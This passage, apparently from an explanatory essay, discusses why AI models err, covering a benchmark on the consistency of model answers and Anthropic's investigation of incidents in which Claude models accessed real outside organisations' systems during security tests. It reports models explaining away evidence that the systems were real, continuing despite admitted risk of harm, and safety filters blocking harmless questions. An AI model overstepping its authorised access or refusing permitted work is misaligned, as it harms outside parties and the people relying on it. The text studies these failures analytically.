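Much stronger models still make both systematic and random errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that need no expert knowledge. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. People who tried a quarter of the questions, without calculators or other help, got about 91 per cent right. But the researchers had chosen questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these figures do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

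Kelly and colleagues focused more on consistency. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63 per cent.

Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model with an independent 99 per cent chance of answering correctly each time would get 16 in a row right only 0.99^16 ≈ 85 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have scored about 0.978^16 ≈ 70 per cent. It scored much higher because its errors were mostly systematic. It got a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right nearly every time. On average across the models,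 about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its tries, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

Even the systematic errors give us little reason to suspect an unusual goal. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting overlapping objects. More reasoning time helped far less with these questions than with text questions. We would expect this if the models could not see the pictures properly, and a goal of miscounting would be a strange explanation.

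Some of the other errors resemble the collectors' mistakes. In 42 cases, a model worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one, which looks like a slip. In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle even though the researchers had changed an important detail. A wrong answer to an altered puzzle does not by itself show whether the model missed the change or detected it but still defaulted to the familiar solution.

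A few failures had nothing to do with ability. Safety filters blocked some of the Claude models' responses, and Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures because the questions were harmless. Counting blocked and cut-off responses as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63 to 67.4 per cent.

### A mistaken belief or too little care

In 2026, Anthropic had to explain why its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations in four incidents during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly and left the models connected.

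Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly described the internet as a simulation, so they seemed to have made an honest mistake. In September, Anthropic revised this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had said.

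For the most serious incident, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time. The copies usually judged that the evidence came from real systems, whereas the model had almost always explained such evidence away or ignored it during the incident. The model was evidently able to interpret the evidence correctly, so a simple lack of ability does not explain the mistake.

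The researchers then changed the evidence and replayed parts of the incident, which is much like telling the stamp collector the prices. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when they told it unambiguously that it was dealing with the real internet.

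Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised targeting the company, the model went ahead much less often, so its belief about what it had permission to do affected its behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved biased reasoning and recklessness, and classified both as misalignment. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond their assigned task or had tried to hide what they were doing. So the incidents do not show a secret final goal like the stamp collector's. But an agent that pursues exactly the task it was given can still have unusual preferences if it cares too little about the harm it does along the way.

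Invented numbers can make this more precise. Suppose that an agent assigns a value of 10 to finishing the exercise and −H to harming a real outsider. If it thinks the outsider is real with probability p, it will go ahead as long as p × H is less than 10. An agent that goes ahead when p is 0.5 but stops when p is 1 must have an H between 10 and 20. It cares about avoiding harm to strangers, but less than twice as much as it cares about finishing the exercise. An agent with an H of 1,000 would stop once p reached 1 per cent.

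This calculation assumes that the agent plans consistently and has definite beliefs, which may not have been true of the model in the most serious incident. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite admitting some chance of real harm, it usually withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It rarely stopped or scaled back what it was doing. The probabilities it stated are therefore not a reliable guide to p.

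The effect of reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch also depended on timing. The model nearly always stopped when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but less than half the time when it had taken three steps since the reminder. An agent that did not care about the limits would have ignored the reminder in both cases. The model behaved more like the weak-willed collector, although it may only have been following the most recent instruction.
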